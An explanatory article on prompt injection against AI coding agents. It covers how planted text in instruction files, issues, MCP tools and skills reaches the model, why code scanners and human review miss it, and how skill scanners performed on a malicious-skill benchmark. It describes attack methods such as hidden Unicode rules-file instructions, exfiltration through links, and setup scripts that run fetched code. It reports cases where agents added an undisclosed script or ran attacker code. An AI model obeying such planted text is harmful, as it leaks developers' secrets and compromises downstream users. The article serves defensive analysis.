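# Prompt injection as a software supply chain and data exfiltration risk: why code review tools miss instructions that AI assistants follow

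## How text that an AI assistant reads can become an instruction

Prompt injection is text that gets a large language model to follow instructions its user or operator did not give. A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and its operator is the company or developer that built a product on it. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves the text in a file, a bug report or a web page, and someone else's assistant reads it during ordinary work, so the attacker has no contact with the model.

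Programmers now hand much of that ordinary work to coding agents, AI assistants that can read and edit files, run commands and call other services for a developer. Examples include Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes three generations of AI coding tools: code completion from 2020, chat assistants from 2022, and since 2024 agents that act on the machine themselves. A misled agent can run a command, whereas a misled completion tool could offer a bad line of code that the programmer still had to accept.

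### One task from request to action

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes in some detail how the company's own agent works in a loop. Its example is a small request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project to readers. The developer types one sentence, but the model receives much more text. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, controls what the model reads, which tools it has and when to ask a person.

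1. The harness assembles a list of items. It holds general instructions for the model, descriptions of the available tools, a note on which files and network connections the agent may use, and the name of the current folder. It also holds project guidance, labelled as coming from the user. That guidance can come from an instruction file, a text file that a coding agent loads for a project; InfoQ (2026) lists one such file, AGENTS.md, among the inputs. The developer's own sentence comes last.
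2. OpenAI's server turns the list into one sequence of tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a scrap of text.
3. The model extends the sequence. What it produces is either a message to the developer or a tool call, which is a request in a set format for the harness to do something, such as open the README.
4. The harness carries out the call and adds the result, here the full text of the README, to the end of the sequence.
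5. The model receives the longer sequence and predicts again. The loop stops when it produces a message and no further tool call.

Each new sequence begins with the entire previous one, so a sentence from a file opened at the third step is still there at the thirtieth, unless the harness has condensed the conversation to save space. One request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

The model only outputs text and never touches the disk. The harness turns that text into action under the developer's account. Codex runs its own command tool in a sandbox, which limits the files and connections a command can reach. But Bolin notes that this sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, the programs that connect an agent to outside tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, so those tools have to enforce their own limits. Gumbley and Ryan point out in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software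 Supply Chain* that developers need elevated privileges to do their jobs, so a compromised assistant may reach production systems from a laptop.

If the README contains a sentence addressed to AI assistants, that sentence joins the sequence at step four. If the model then predicts the tool call specified in that sentence, the harness executes it like any other. The call contains no record of which sentence led to it.

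### Why no parser separates instructions from data

Conventional software uses parsers, which apply a fixed grammar to split an input into parts and determine which parts are commands. A language model receives a sequence of tokens that has no such grammar. Labels mark who supplied each part, but they are also tokens in the sequence, and the model has only learned, with varying reliability, to take account of them.

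The consequences became widely known in September 2022, when Riley Goodside showed that OpenAI's GPT-3 would obey a sentence inside a passage he had asked it to translate, even when his request warned it about this. The next day, the programmer Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. A Twitter user had used the phrase that May, and the company Preamble had reported the weakness to OpenAI the same month. Willison has since complained that people confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model out of its own safety rules. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model vendor that doesn't concern them.

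He took the name from SQL injection. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. A carelessly written website builds its query by inserting whatever a visitor typed into the text of a command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL where a name should go can get the database to run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program gives the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the value for the blank separately, so the database treats whatever the value contains as data, not as part of the command.

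Willison hoped for the same separation in language models, with one input for instructions and another for data. He also noted that one GPT-3 model already took the two separately and was still open to injection. Separate inputs help little if their contents end up in one sequence. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) admitted that he had no reliable defence. In April 2023 he added a note to the original post saying that parameterised prompts looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

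In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, used this to argue against the analogy itself in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He reasons that a database distinguishes internally between instructions, which it executes, and data, which it stores or uses, and that parameterised queries enforce this distinction. A language model has no such distinction to enforce, because it only predicts the next token. He concludes that engineers who think of prompt injection as a new SQL injection will wait for a fix that may never come.

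He instead proposes a comparison with the "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable". The sensible aim is therefore to make attacks less likely and less damaging, and to keep models out of systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

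This argument is about architecture and doesn't establish how often a given model will be fooled. A well-trained model might be fooled very rarely, and OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) predicts that a maximally intelligent model will resist manipulation better than a human employee would. But this resistance is only statistical, whereas a parameterised query works for every possible input. The difference matters because attackers choose their inputs and can try again. Willison remarks that in web security, stopping 95% of attacks is a failing grade.

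### Teaching a model whom to obey

AI companies have tried to make up for this gap in the architecture by training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of the sources that instructions can come from. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) defines the hierarchy in terms of which instruction prevails when sources of different priority conflict. OpenAI ranks the system message highest, then the developer (the operator, in the terms used above), then the user, then the output of tools. Anthropic makes a similar distinction. In *Claude’s Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith reserve the word "principals" for those whose instructions Claude models should give weight to, which are Anthropic, operators and users. Claude should consider the interests of third parties, but they are not principals. Askell and Carlsmith also acknowledge that Claude's behaviour might not always live up to the constitution.

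Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state OpenAI's rule exactly. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible responses. Go down the ranking one role at a time, and let $C_i$ be the responses that the $i$-th role's instructions allow. Then

$B_i = B_{i-1} \cap C_i$ if that set is not empty, and $B_i = B_{i-1}$ otherwise.

Each lower-priority source can further narrow the choice of response, but its instructions are dropped if they are incompatible with those from higher-priority sources. For example, if the system message forbids revealing a PIN and a web page asks for it, no response can satisfy both, so the system message takes precedence.

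The rule settles conflicts between instructions, but a planted sentence need not conflict with anything. If no higher-ranked instruction forbids the agent to contact a certain server, then, on a literal reading, a request in a tool result to contact it only selects among permitted actions. OpenAI's public summary adds that a model should ignore malicious instructions in tool output, so the model has to recognise which instructions are malicious. The rule also ranks text by the channel through which it arrives, which is a poor guide to who wrote it. Codex presents project guidance as a user message and a README opened by a tool as tool output. A stranger may have written both, yet the same sentence ranks higher in the project guidance than in the README.

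Training helps models follow higher-ranked instructions when lower-ranked ones conflict with them. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI had one model write conflicting low-ranked messages against the current version of another, GPT-5-Mini. A short program checked each answer, and reinforcement learning rewarded those that kept to the higher-ranked instruction. Across 16 benchmarks, the share of answers that did so rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The trained model also got the maximum score on a fixed internal set of prompt injections against agents. When human testers adapted their attacks to the model, the share of answers that kept to the higher-ranked instruction rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so roughly one attempt in eight still succeeded. This last result matters most to defenders, because real attackers adapt too. The training tasks were also deliberately simple, such as guarding a PIN or keeping to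 an output format, while a repository full of other people's prose is messier.

According to *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), the ranking can fail because a model misses the relevant instruction, notices it but gets the precedence wrong, or reasons correctly and still gives a non-compliant answer. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models learn fewer than five ranks and that it is unclear whether they can generalise to more. One coding session may mix text from dozens of authors who deserve different amounts of trust. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) calls the whole boundary brittle, citing tests of commercial models.

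### Where the text comes from

In Goodside's examples, the user was the attacker. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* to describe attacks in which the user is the victim. They tested these attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on mock applications built around GPT-4, and on GitHub Copilot, which at that time only completed code. In one demonstration, text planted on a web page led Bing Chat to coax a user into giving his name and then to build the name into a link. The planted text set the goal, and the model generated the persuasive messages itself. Bing Chat also cut off certain prompts when a user typed them but followed similar prompts when they came from a web page.

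The Copilot test by Greshake and colleagues is an early version of the problem discussed here. They put instructions in the comments or documentation of a software package, and these could change the code that Copilot suggested to a developer who had the package open. The effect was fragile and much weaker inside larger applications. They also granted that anyone who imports a malicious package is already running the attacker's code, but argued that only a human reading the code could catch the injected text. All of these demonstrations were built by hand on models that are now long out of date, and they yield no success rates. The idea that a language model processing untrusted text is close to a computer executing untrusted code has lasted.

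A present-day coding agent takes in far more text than Copilot did. The table draws largely on Maloyan and Namiot's catalogue of delivery routes.

| Where the text sits | Who can put it there | How it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction files such as AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or Cursor's rules files | The repository's owner, or anyone whose change the owner accepts | The harness loads them as guidance |
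| Code comments, READMEs, package manifests (lists of a package's contents and dependencies) | Contributors to the project or to any package it uses | The agent opens the file |
| Issues (bug reports and requests) and pull requests (proposed changes submitted for review) | On a public repository, usually anyone with an account | The agent fetches them to fix a bug or review a change |
| Documentation sites and other web pages | Whoever controls the page | The agent searches or browses |
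| MCP servers: tool descriptions and results | The server's publisher, and anyone whose content the server passes on | The harness lists the tools and appends their results |
| Skills, add-ons that combine written instructions with optional scripts | The skill's publisher | The harness loads the instructions |

A rules file can include characters that are invisible on the screen. Some tools load a project's instruction files only after the developer grants folder trust, a one-time decision to let the tool use the folder's contents. For most routes, though, an attacker needs very little. The weakest attacker in Maloyan and Namiot's scheme can post issues and publish web pages but has no access to private repositories or the victim's computer.

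Planted text also doesn't have to look like an attack. OpenAI reports that the most effective real cases increasingly resemble social engineering, which means deceiving an employee with a plausible story. One email that outside researchers reported to the company in 2025 read like routine office correspondence about staffing and worked in half of the tests.

### Reaching many developers and getting data out

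The software supply chain is all the outside code, packages, tools and services that go into a piece of software. In a common supply chain attack, somebody slips malicious code into a popular package, and everyone who installs the package receives it. Prompt injection can spread the same way using only prose. A paragraph planted in a widely used library's documentation doesn't affect a programmer who reads it, but can affect any agent that opens the file. This is why Gumbley and Ryan want teams to vet MCP servers and rules files as strictly as they vet code libraries. If an agent follows an instruction to add a compromised package or alter the source code, the people who later use that software are also exposed, even if they have never used an agent.

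Exfiltration means moving private data to a place where an attacker can read it. On a developer's machine, that data includes source code, passwords and keys to other services. The agent can send it without a file-transfer tool, because a web request can carry information in its address. Willison notes that a tool that loads an image or shows the user a link to click is enough.

One piece of planted text can spread through the supply chain to many machines and instruct the AI assistant on each one to send data to the attacker. If that data includes a key for publishing packages, the attacker could also plant text in the victim's own packages and so reach the victim's users.

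An agent is vulnerable to data theft when it has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. His example, GitHub's MCP server, had all three in a single tool. It could read issues that anyone may file on a public repository, read private repositories, and open pull requests that the public can see. OpenAI uses a broader test with two parts, borrowed from conventional security engineering: a "source", through which an attacker can influence the system, and a "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. This test also covers harms that the trifecta leaves out, since an agent with no secrets and no network connection can still delete files or write a flaw into a program.

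By Willison's account, vendors have usually fixed such leaks by blocking the ways a misled model could send data out. They can do this only inside their own products. MCP encourages users to combine tools from different makers, so one tool may give the model access to private data and another may let it send that data out. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about agents in general, noting that as they gain tools and data sources, the attack surface extends well beyond any single user's prompt. Coding agents are an especially difficult case because their job typically involves all three parts of the trifecta. They work on private code, read what strangers have written, and need the network to fetch packages.

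## What code review and security scanners inspect, and what they leave out

Most software projects have automated scanners and a human reviewer check changes from outside contributors before accepting them. In principle, these checks could catch planted instructions before a coding agent reads them. The tools' documentation shows fairly precisely what they examine, and therefore where they would fail.

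Suppose a contributor opens a pull request that adds one sentence to a project's AGENTS.md file, asking agents to run the full test suite before they finish a change. The guidance is sensible, but its effect depends on the agent, its task and its permissions, which the pull request doesn't show. A chat assistant with no command tool can't run the tests. An agent asked to explain a function has no change to finish, so it probably won't run them. An agent fixing a bug will run them, perhaps in a sandbox, or perhaps with the developer's own credentials on a laptop whose settings point the tests at a live database, where they could overwrite real data.

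### Static analysis follows data through code

Static analysis checks files for dangerous patterns without running them. For security, it usually uses taint tracking, which the documentation for the scanner Semgrep defines as following untrusted data through a program. A rule lists sources, where untrusted data enters, and sinks, the operations where it could do harm. It can also list sanitizers, which make the data safe on the way. In an SQL injection through a website's name field, the source is that field and the sink is the call that sends a query to the database.

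The scanner builds a graph $G$ of how values can move through the program. It raises an alert when $G$ contains a path from a source $s \in S$ to a sink $t \in T$ that passes through no sanitizer, where $S$ and $T$ are the sets of sources and sinks.

CodeQL, the engine behind GitHub's code scanning, turns a project's code into a database and runs queries on it. According to GitHub's *About data flow analysis*, the nodes of CodeQL's data flow graph are the parts of a program that carry values at run time. Taint tracking also covers derived values. If $x$ is untrusted and the program computes $y = x + 1$, then $y$ is also untrusted.

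The method depends on people having listed the right sources and sinks. In an example from Tweag (2025), data from a web request reached a Python function that runs commands, but CodeQL raised no alert. The function came from sarge, a library CodeQL had no description of, and CodeQL doesn't inspect the source code of a project's dependencies. Unlisted sources also lead to missed flaws. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support...* (2026) reports that CodeQL now treats certain inputs to C# web pages as sources, so its existing SQL injection query can find flaws that involve them.

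For the test-suite sentence, CodeQL doesn't look for a path at all. GitHub's *Supported languages and frameworks* lists the file extensions that CodeQL reads, which cover program code, web pages, and structured formats such as JSON and YAML. The list includes neither plain text nor Markdown, the format of AGENTS.md and most READMEs. GitHub's *Code scanning with CodeQL* warns that running the tool on unsupported languages may produce no alerts and an incomplete analysis. A pull request that changes only AGENTS.md can therefore produce no alerts because CodeQL had nothing to analyse.

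Adding Markdown to the list would be easy but would help little, because the sentence contains neither a source nor a sink. No code in the project reads AGENTS.md. The harness reads it on a developer's machine, outside the repository being scanned. Moving the sentence into a code comment makes little difference. CodeQL parses the file containing the comment, but its data flow graph omits comments because they carry no value at run time.

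A scanner's developers could extend the graph to include the agent. Repository files would be sources, the agent's command tool would be a sink, and the model would connect them, since any text it reads may influence any call it makes. But then a path would run from every file to every tool, and no known operation on the text qualifies as a sanitizer. The scanner would raise the same alert about the licence file as about AGENTS.md, with or without the new sentence. The alert would describe the agent's design correctly but wouldn't help reviewers decide which pull requests to reject.

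CodeQL now has a query for prompt injection, which GitHub announced in July 2026. It finds JavaScript and TypeScript code that passes user text into a model's system prompt, the highest-ranked instructions the model receives from the developer's program. The sinks are calls to the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google programming libraries. This is ordinary taint tracking, and it works because the program under examination contains both ends of the path. The changelog, GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0* (2026), shows a limit of this approach. GitHub reclassified an older OpenAI call as a user-prompt sink because the call takes a single free-form prompt "with no role separation". The query can catch a chatbot developer's careless mistake, but it has nothing to examine in a project whose code never calls a model, even if its contributors use coding agents.

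### Checks against lists of known problems

Dependency checking takes a project's package manifests and its lock files, which record the exact version of every package in use. According to GitHub's *Dependency review*, the tool shows which packages a pull request adds, removes or updates, how old they are and how many other projects use them. It also checks them for known vulnerabilities, and project owners can have it block the merge if it finds any. This check only catches problems that somebody has already found and recorded against a package's name and version. GitHub's *Reviewing dependency changes in a pull request* suggests that reviewers may also want to read the source diff, the line-by-line display of what changed. The test-suite sentence changes no manifest, so dependency review doesn't show it.

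Secret scanning covers much more text. GitHub's *Secret scanning* describes a tool that searches a repository's entire history, on every branch, for passwords, keys and other credentials. The tool also searches issues, pull request descriptions, discussions and wikis, which make up much of the prose that a coding agent might read. It therefore scans both AGENTS.md and the issue tracker, but it passes the test-suite sentence because the sentence contains no credential. Many credentials follow a fixed format that a program can match, while a request to run some tests does not.

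Malware signatures are more general because the analyst chooses the pattern. In YARA, a tool for identifying malware, each rule consists of a set of text or byte patterns and a true-or-false condition that combines them. An analyst with a copy of an earlier prompt injection could write a rule that flags any file repeating an exact sentence from it. But an attacker can easily reword the sentence, whereas an altered malicious program at least has to keep working. A signature for the test-suite sentence would be easy to write but impractical, because it would flag every project that follows the same good practice.

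### What a human reviewer can judge

The human reviewer is the only one of these checks that understands the sentence. A reviewer will read it in the diff, find it reasonable and rightly approve it. In doing so, the reviewer assumes that the screen shows everything the machine will read and that they can foresee what the text will do. The second assumption is often fair for code, but to foresee the effect of the test-suite sentence, the reviewer would need to know which agents the other contributors use and what those agents may access.

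OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, guidance from a non-profit software security foundation, recommends that projects treat instruction files as security-critical, review them as strictly as changes to the CI/CD pipeline (the automated jobs that test, build or publish the software), and automatically flag every pull request that touches one. Because the check goes by the file's name regardless of wording, it would flag the test-suite sentence along with every other edit to AGENTS.md, which is tolerable because such files are few. It doesn't cover text that never goes through a pull request.

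OWASP also warns that agents often edit files beyond the request, and that reviewers who concentrate on the requested change miss the other edits. It calls this the most common review failure in agentic coding but gives no figures. The claim is plausible, and it matters here because extra edits by an agent misled by prompt injection would also appear alongside the requested change.

Where the sentence sits decides which of these checks has any chance of examining it.

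| Location of the sentence | CodeQL | Dependency review | Secret scanning | Human review before an agent can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md or README | Doesn't read the file type | Doesn't apply | Searches for credentials only | Yes, if the change goes through a pull request |
| Comment in a source file | Parses the file, but a comment carries no value to trace | Doesn't apply | Searches for credentials only | Yes, if the change goes through a pull request |
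| Issue or comment on an issue | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Searches for credentials only | No, the text is live once someone posts it |
| README of an outside package | Doesn't inspect dependencies | Checks the package's name and version | Doesn't apply unless the project stores a copy | Rarely, since the diff shows only the package's name and version |
| Outside web page | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | No |

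### When the same words are safe in one place and dangerous in another

Scanners would miss some injected instructions even if they opened every file in the table, because the wording alone often doesn't show whether an instruction is dangerous.

Snyk's *Why Your “Skill Scanner” Is Just False Security (and Maybe Malware)* (2026) argues that scanners can't reliably identify dangerous skills by matching words. A request for shell access, meaning permission to run commands, is normal in a tool that deploys software but alarming in a recipe finder, and a scanner that matches words has to flag both or pass both. Nobody can list every way of asking a model to do something harmful, either. Snyk tested a community scanner called Skill Defender on a skill that Snyk had built to send the name of the user's computer to an outside server. Skill Defender found nothing wrong with the skill, but reported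 20 problems in its own files because they contained the list of dangerous phrases it searches for. One hand-made test gives no detection rate, and Snyk sells a competing product. The false alarm does show that a pattern matcher can't distinguish between quoting a dangerous instruction in order to recognise it and giving one.

Code has a fixed language definition, so two people can work out what a line will do given certain inputs. The effect of an English sentence depends on which model reads it, what else is in the model's input, and to some extent on chance. Snyk overstates this contrast when it describes code as "structured, finite, and deterministic". GitHub's own documentation lists behaviour that isn't determined until run time among the difficulties of data flow analysis, and a script that deletes files may be fine in one place and disastrous in another.

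Snyk's remedy is a scanner that uses a language model to judge a skill's purpose. This should catch the mismatch in the recipe finder, which is visible in the skill's own files. It can't determine whether the test-suite sentence is safe, because the files don't show whether a contributor's laptop connects to a live database. The scanner's model also reads untrusted text, so it is vulnerable to prompt injection, as are the AI reviewers in some build pipelines.

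### Text that people cannot see

A reviewer can't judge text that the screen doesn't show, a problem older than coding agents. In 2021, Boucher and Anderson showed in *Trojan Source* that a file could display one program to a reviewer while the compiler, which translates source code into a runnable form, processed a different one. The attack used a legitimate feature of Unicode, the standard for encoding the world's writing systems. Because Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, Unicode has invisible control characters that change the order in which text appears. Most compilers ignored these characters inside comments and quoted text, so an attacker could make a security check look like working code on screen while the compiler skipped it as a comment. Boucher and Anderson built working examples in 12 programming languages.

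Researchers contacted 19 companies and organisations about bidirectional Unicode characters in source code, and nine committed to a patch. Rust's compiler now rejects the characters and GCC warns about them, while the Java team said code editors should handle the problem. GitHub added a notice to affected files, which it announced in *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text*.

Boucher and Anderson also had GitHub search for the pattern in more than a billion commits (saved changes) from January to mid-October 2021. The search found 7,444, and 98.8% of the results were false positives (harmless items wrongly flagged). The researchers suspected that most of these came from developer tools that insert the characters incorrectly. Invisible characters are still a rare case in which a simple mechanical check works well. The search flagged fewer than one commit in 130,000, so a typical project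 would hardly ever see an alert.

The same kind of gap appeared again with AI assistants. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, March 2025) describes an attack that Karliner's company, Pillar Security, named the Rules File Backdoor. Pillar's researchers put instructions into one of Cursor's rules files, using characters that people can't see but that a model still receives as tokens. They then asked Cursor's agent for a simple web page. The agent trusted the rules file as project guidance, so it followed the hidden instructions and added a script from an outside site to the page. Its reply didn't mention the script. Pillar demonstrated the same attack on GitHub Copilot. GitHub's pull request view did not show the hidden text, so a reviewer could have approved the file without noticing the instructions, and every later session in the project would have loaded it.

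Cursor replied that the risk was the users' responsibility, and did not change its position after Pillar sent a fuller demonstration. GitHub answered that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. On 1 May 2025, however, GitHub (2025) announced a warning on any file that contains hidden Unicode text. It noted that such text may be interpreted differently from how it appears, "especially by AI", and referred readers to Pillar's work.

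Karliner reports no success rate, and his claim that the attack gets malicious code past typical reviews needs qualifying. Although the instruction was invisible, the script it added was an ordinary line in the generated page, where a reviewer could notice it and a static analyser could parse it. GitHub's original answer therefore had some merit. It is weaker for agents that run commands, because a command can do damage before there is any diff to review.

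People also miss things that are visible in principle. Slashdot's *Curl Warns GitHub About 'Malicious Unicode' Security Issue* relays an account by Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used data-transfer program. A contributor swapped one letter in a pull request for a look-alike from another alphabet, and no human reviewer or automated job noticed. Curl has since added a job that checks the text encoding of every file. Such checks take little effort to add, and projects should have them. But they won't catch a plausible sentence in plain English, like the test-suite request, because it needs no hidden characters.

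### Harmful content that arrives at run time

A project can also pass review because the harmful part isn't in it yet. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, June 2026) demonstrates this in a report for 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI. A developer asked Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. The agent trusted the project's setup notes and an error message that asked for a routine initialisation step, so it ran the project's setup script. The script fetched a value from a record that the attacker controlled and executed it. This gave the attacker a live session on the machine as the developer's user, with access to the keys stored there.

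Hall and Engelbrecht write that no scanner would ever catch the payload and no human reviewer would ever see it. That is true of the payload itself, which SecurityWeek also stresses was never in the repository, and which the attacker could replace at any time without touching the repository. But the setup script was in the repository and executed whatever it fetched, so part of the attack was open to inspection. Taint tracking is designed to find untrusted data, such as data from the network, that reaches a command, and a careful reviewer could object to the script without knowing what the record contained. CodeQL might well have missed the script because its list of supported languages doesn't include shell scripts.

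The demonstration is also a borderline case of prompt injection, because the planted text did not conflict with the developer's request. The developer wanted the project running, and the agent followed the documented steps. A person following the same notes would have ended up in the same position. Hall and Engelbrecht report one successful run on one agent and no failure rate. They propose that agents show everything a setup command will run, including the scripts it calls and anything those scripts fetch. This would help only if the agent then ran the exact copy it had shown, since the record may have changed in the meantime.

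### Have build scripts always run unreviewed code?

A sceptic could reply that none of this is new. Installing a package or building a project has long meant running a stranger's code, usually without reading it. OWASP lists package scripts, Makefiles and Dockerfiles among the files that execute automatically during installation, building or testing, and all three predate coding agents. Greshake and colleagues conceded a similar point in 2023 about people who import malicious packages.

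The objection holds for projects that the developer was going to build and run anyway. An attacker who controls such a repository can put the harmful code in a build script and doesn't need prompt injection. Most of the harm in the 0DIN demonstration is of this kind. The difference was that the agent ran the setup step without anyone having to decide to. A person might have read the script first, although Hall and Engelbrecht did not test whether people do.

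Reading an issue, an unfamiliar library or a stranger's pull request doesn't normally execute anything. But if a developer asks an agent that can run commands to summarise, explain or review that material, instructions in it may lead the agent to run some. The precautions that projects take with build scripts don't cover issues and web pages, which have never been part of a build. Posting an issue also requires far less access than changing a build script. And the agent can compose the harmful command itself, in which case no file in the repository contains a command for a scanner to find.

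### Settings that run commands and sentences that need a model

Discussions of malicious project files often group together two kinds that need different defences. Some files contain settings that make a program execute a command. Others contain instructions in ordinary language, which have an effect only if a model reads and acts on them.

SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code*, from June 2026, describes how VS Code, Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and several package managers accept project settings files that contain commands. Some of these tools run the commands when a developer opens the folder or starts an agent session, usually after the developer has marked the folder as trusted. Others run them when someone installs packages or runs tests. SafeDep, which sells supply chain security tools, says that almost nobody reviews these files, but gives no figures.

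The editor or harness executes the setting as written, the same way each time and without involving a model, so training models to resist manipulation makes no difference. A conventional scanner can detect the command because it sits in a known field of a structured file. CodeQL already reads JSON and YAML, and GitHub maintains queries for one important type of executable setting, the workflow files that define automated jobs on its platform. In the attack that SafeDep examined, settings files for seven tools carried the same short command. A scanner with a list of the relevant fields could have reported all seven. It might not be able to determine whether the command was harmful, but it could show a reviewer that opening the folder or installing its packages would run something, which is most of what the reviewer needs.

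The test-suite sentence in AGENTS.md has no such field. It may lead an agent to run a command on one machine and do nothing on another, and changing the model can change the result even if the file stays the same. Better training and limits on what the agent may do after reading the file both help.

Many files mix the two. An instruction file may include an instruction to run a script in the same repository, and skills are designed to work this way. A scanner can analyse the script and report what it would do, but whether the script runs depends on the surrounding prose and on the model that reads it.

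## Scanners tested on known malicious add-ons

People share skills through public registries such as ClawHub, which serves users of the OpenClaw agent. Each skill comes with a description of its purpose, and several companies offer scanners that assess a skill before anyone installs it. Snyk's single hand-made skill couldn't show how often such scanners are right, because measuring that requires a large collection of skills already labeled malicious or harmless.

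In June 2026, Guo, Jia and colleagues published *MalSkillBench*, for which they collected 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones and ran 12 scanner configurations on all of them.

### Building malicious skills and running them

A language model wrote 3,214 of the malicious skills, 703 came from public registries, and 27 came from the test files of existing scanners. The team relied on generated skills because the real ones were very similar to each other. The generated skills fall into three types, based on where the harmful part is.

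| Type | Where the harmful part sits | Generated | Passed the check | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | In a script or a block of code | 1,425 | 1,346 | 94.5% |
| Prompt injection | In the written instructions, while the scripts are harmless | 1,714 | 1,300 | 75.8% |
| Mixed | In both: the agent follows the instructions to prepare something that a script then uses | 618 | 568 | 91.9% |

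The team also varied the kind of harm, from stealing credentials to changing the agent's goal, and where the harmful part appeared in the skill, which gave 108 combinations. They generated the skills with a version of Qwen3.5 without its trained refusals. For each skill, they gave the model examples from real malicious packages or published prompt injections, along with a popular harmless skill to use as a disguise.

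Each candidate then had to show that it did something.

1. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, loaded the skill in an isolated container and received an ordinary request that matched the skill's stated purpose.
2. Monitoring software recorded the agent's network connections, file access and processes, as well as its written replies.
3. A program searched these records for signs listed in advance, such as a connection to a particular domain.
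4. A second language model judged whether the expected behaviour had occurred and gave its confidence as a number from 0 to 1.

A skill entered the benchmark if, for at least one of the behaviours it should produce, the program found a listed sign of that behaviour or the second model's confidence for it was at least 0.7. Otherwise the generator could try again, up to three times, with an explanation of what had gone wrong.

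This is strong evidence for code injection, since a typical sample left seven matching signs in the records. Prompt injection often leaves no such trace, so the verdict depends mostly on the second model. That model classified the agent as changing its behaviour as intended, noticing the injection and refusing, or behaving normally. Either of the first two outcomes counted as a pass. A "verified" prompt injection may therefore have failed against the only agent it was tested on, and the published results don't separate the two outcomes. Two researchers did check 300 generated skills by hand, 100 of each type, and agreed with every label.

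The harmless skills are the 4,000 most downloaded on ClawHub that had passed the registry's own screening.

### What the scanners caught and what they wrongly flagged

| Scanner | Method | Recall | Harmless skills flagged (of 4,000) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 4 | 0.1% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Fixed rules | 28.7% | 82 | 2.1% |
| Panguard, static mode | Fixed rules | 18.6% | 229 | 5.7% |
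| SkillScan | Fixed rules | 14.5% | 244 | 6.1% |
| Cisco, static mode | Fixed rules | 35.6% | 384 | 9.6% |
| Sentry, static mode | Fixed rules | 28.7% | 548 | 13.7% |
| Skill Security Scan | Fixed rules | 8.7% | 858 | 21.5% |
| SkillScan-Security | Fixed rules | 84.0% | 2,542 | 63.6% |
| LLM Guard | Language model | 44.6% | 1,215 | 30.4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 620 | 15.5% |
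| Cisco with a language model | Rules and language model | 92.7% | 1,465 | 36.6% |
| Sentry, full mode | Rules and language model | 98.4% | 937 | 23.4% |

No scanner has both high recall and few false alarms. Skill Security Scan flagged a larger share of the harmless skills than of the malicious ones, so an alarm from it is weak evidence that a skill is safe. Adding a language model greatly raised recall for both Cisco and Sentry, but it also produced more false alarms. Guo and colleagues explain that a model reads the instructions and scripts together and infers what the skill is for. This lets it catch harmful steps that match no rule, but also makes it more likely to flag harmless skills that install helper programs, run commands or ask for access tokens.

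According to the paper's abstract, the strongest detector reaches 98.4% recall on code injection but "collapses" on prompt injection. The paper's results contradict this. The 98.4% is the overall recall of Sentry's full mode, which also caught 97.6% of the prompt injections and more than 91% of every kind of harm. The sharp drops were in other tools' results.

| Scanner | Code injection | Mixed | Prompt injection |
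|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Cisco with a language model | 96.5% | 98.9% | 83.1% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2% | 99.1% | 74.8% |
| Cisco, static mode | 46.9% | 72.0% | 18.7% |

(These figures appear to cover only the generated skills, since they add up to the overall results on that basis.)

The recall of Cisco's static mode falls by more than half when the harmful content is in prose rather than code, as expected of rules written mainly for code. The two middle tools, AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's language model mode, have the most trouble with skills that bias what the agent tells its user, catching 35.8% and 32.1% of them. Legitimate skills also include instructions about what role an agent should take and how it should answer, so such instructions don't distinguish malicious skills.

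### The 703 skills from public registries

To find real cases, the team started with published reports of malicious skills, searched ClawHub for others by the same accounts, and recovered deleted skills from the history of the repositories that had hosted them. Two researchers read each skill before it entered the collection.

The collection is narrow. Only 50 accounts published the 703 skills, and two of those accounts published 569. In 607 cases, the user or agent trusted a prerequisite named in the skill's setup notes, and installing it ran the attacker's program. About a third of the skills targeted cryptocurrency. Only 12 were designed to change the agent's goals, identity or rules, an attack with no equivalent in malicious packages. The team also describes a skill whose setup step altered the agent's settings so that every later session fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the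 user never touched the skill again.

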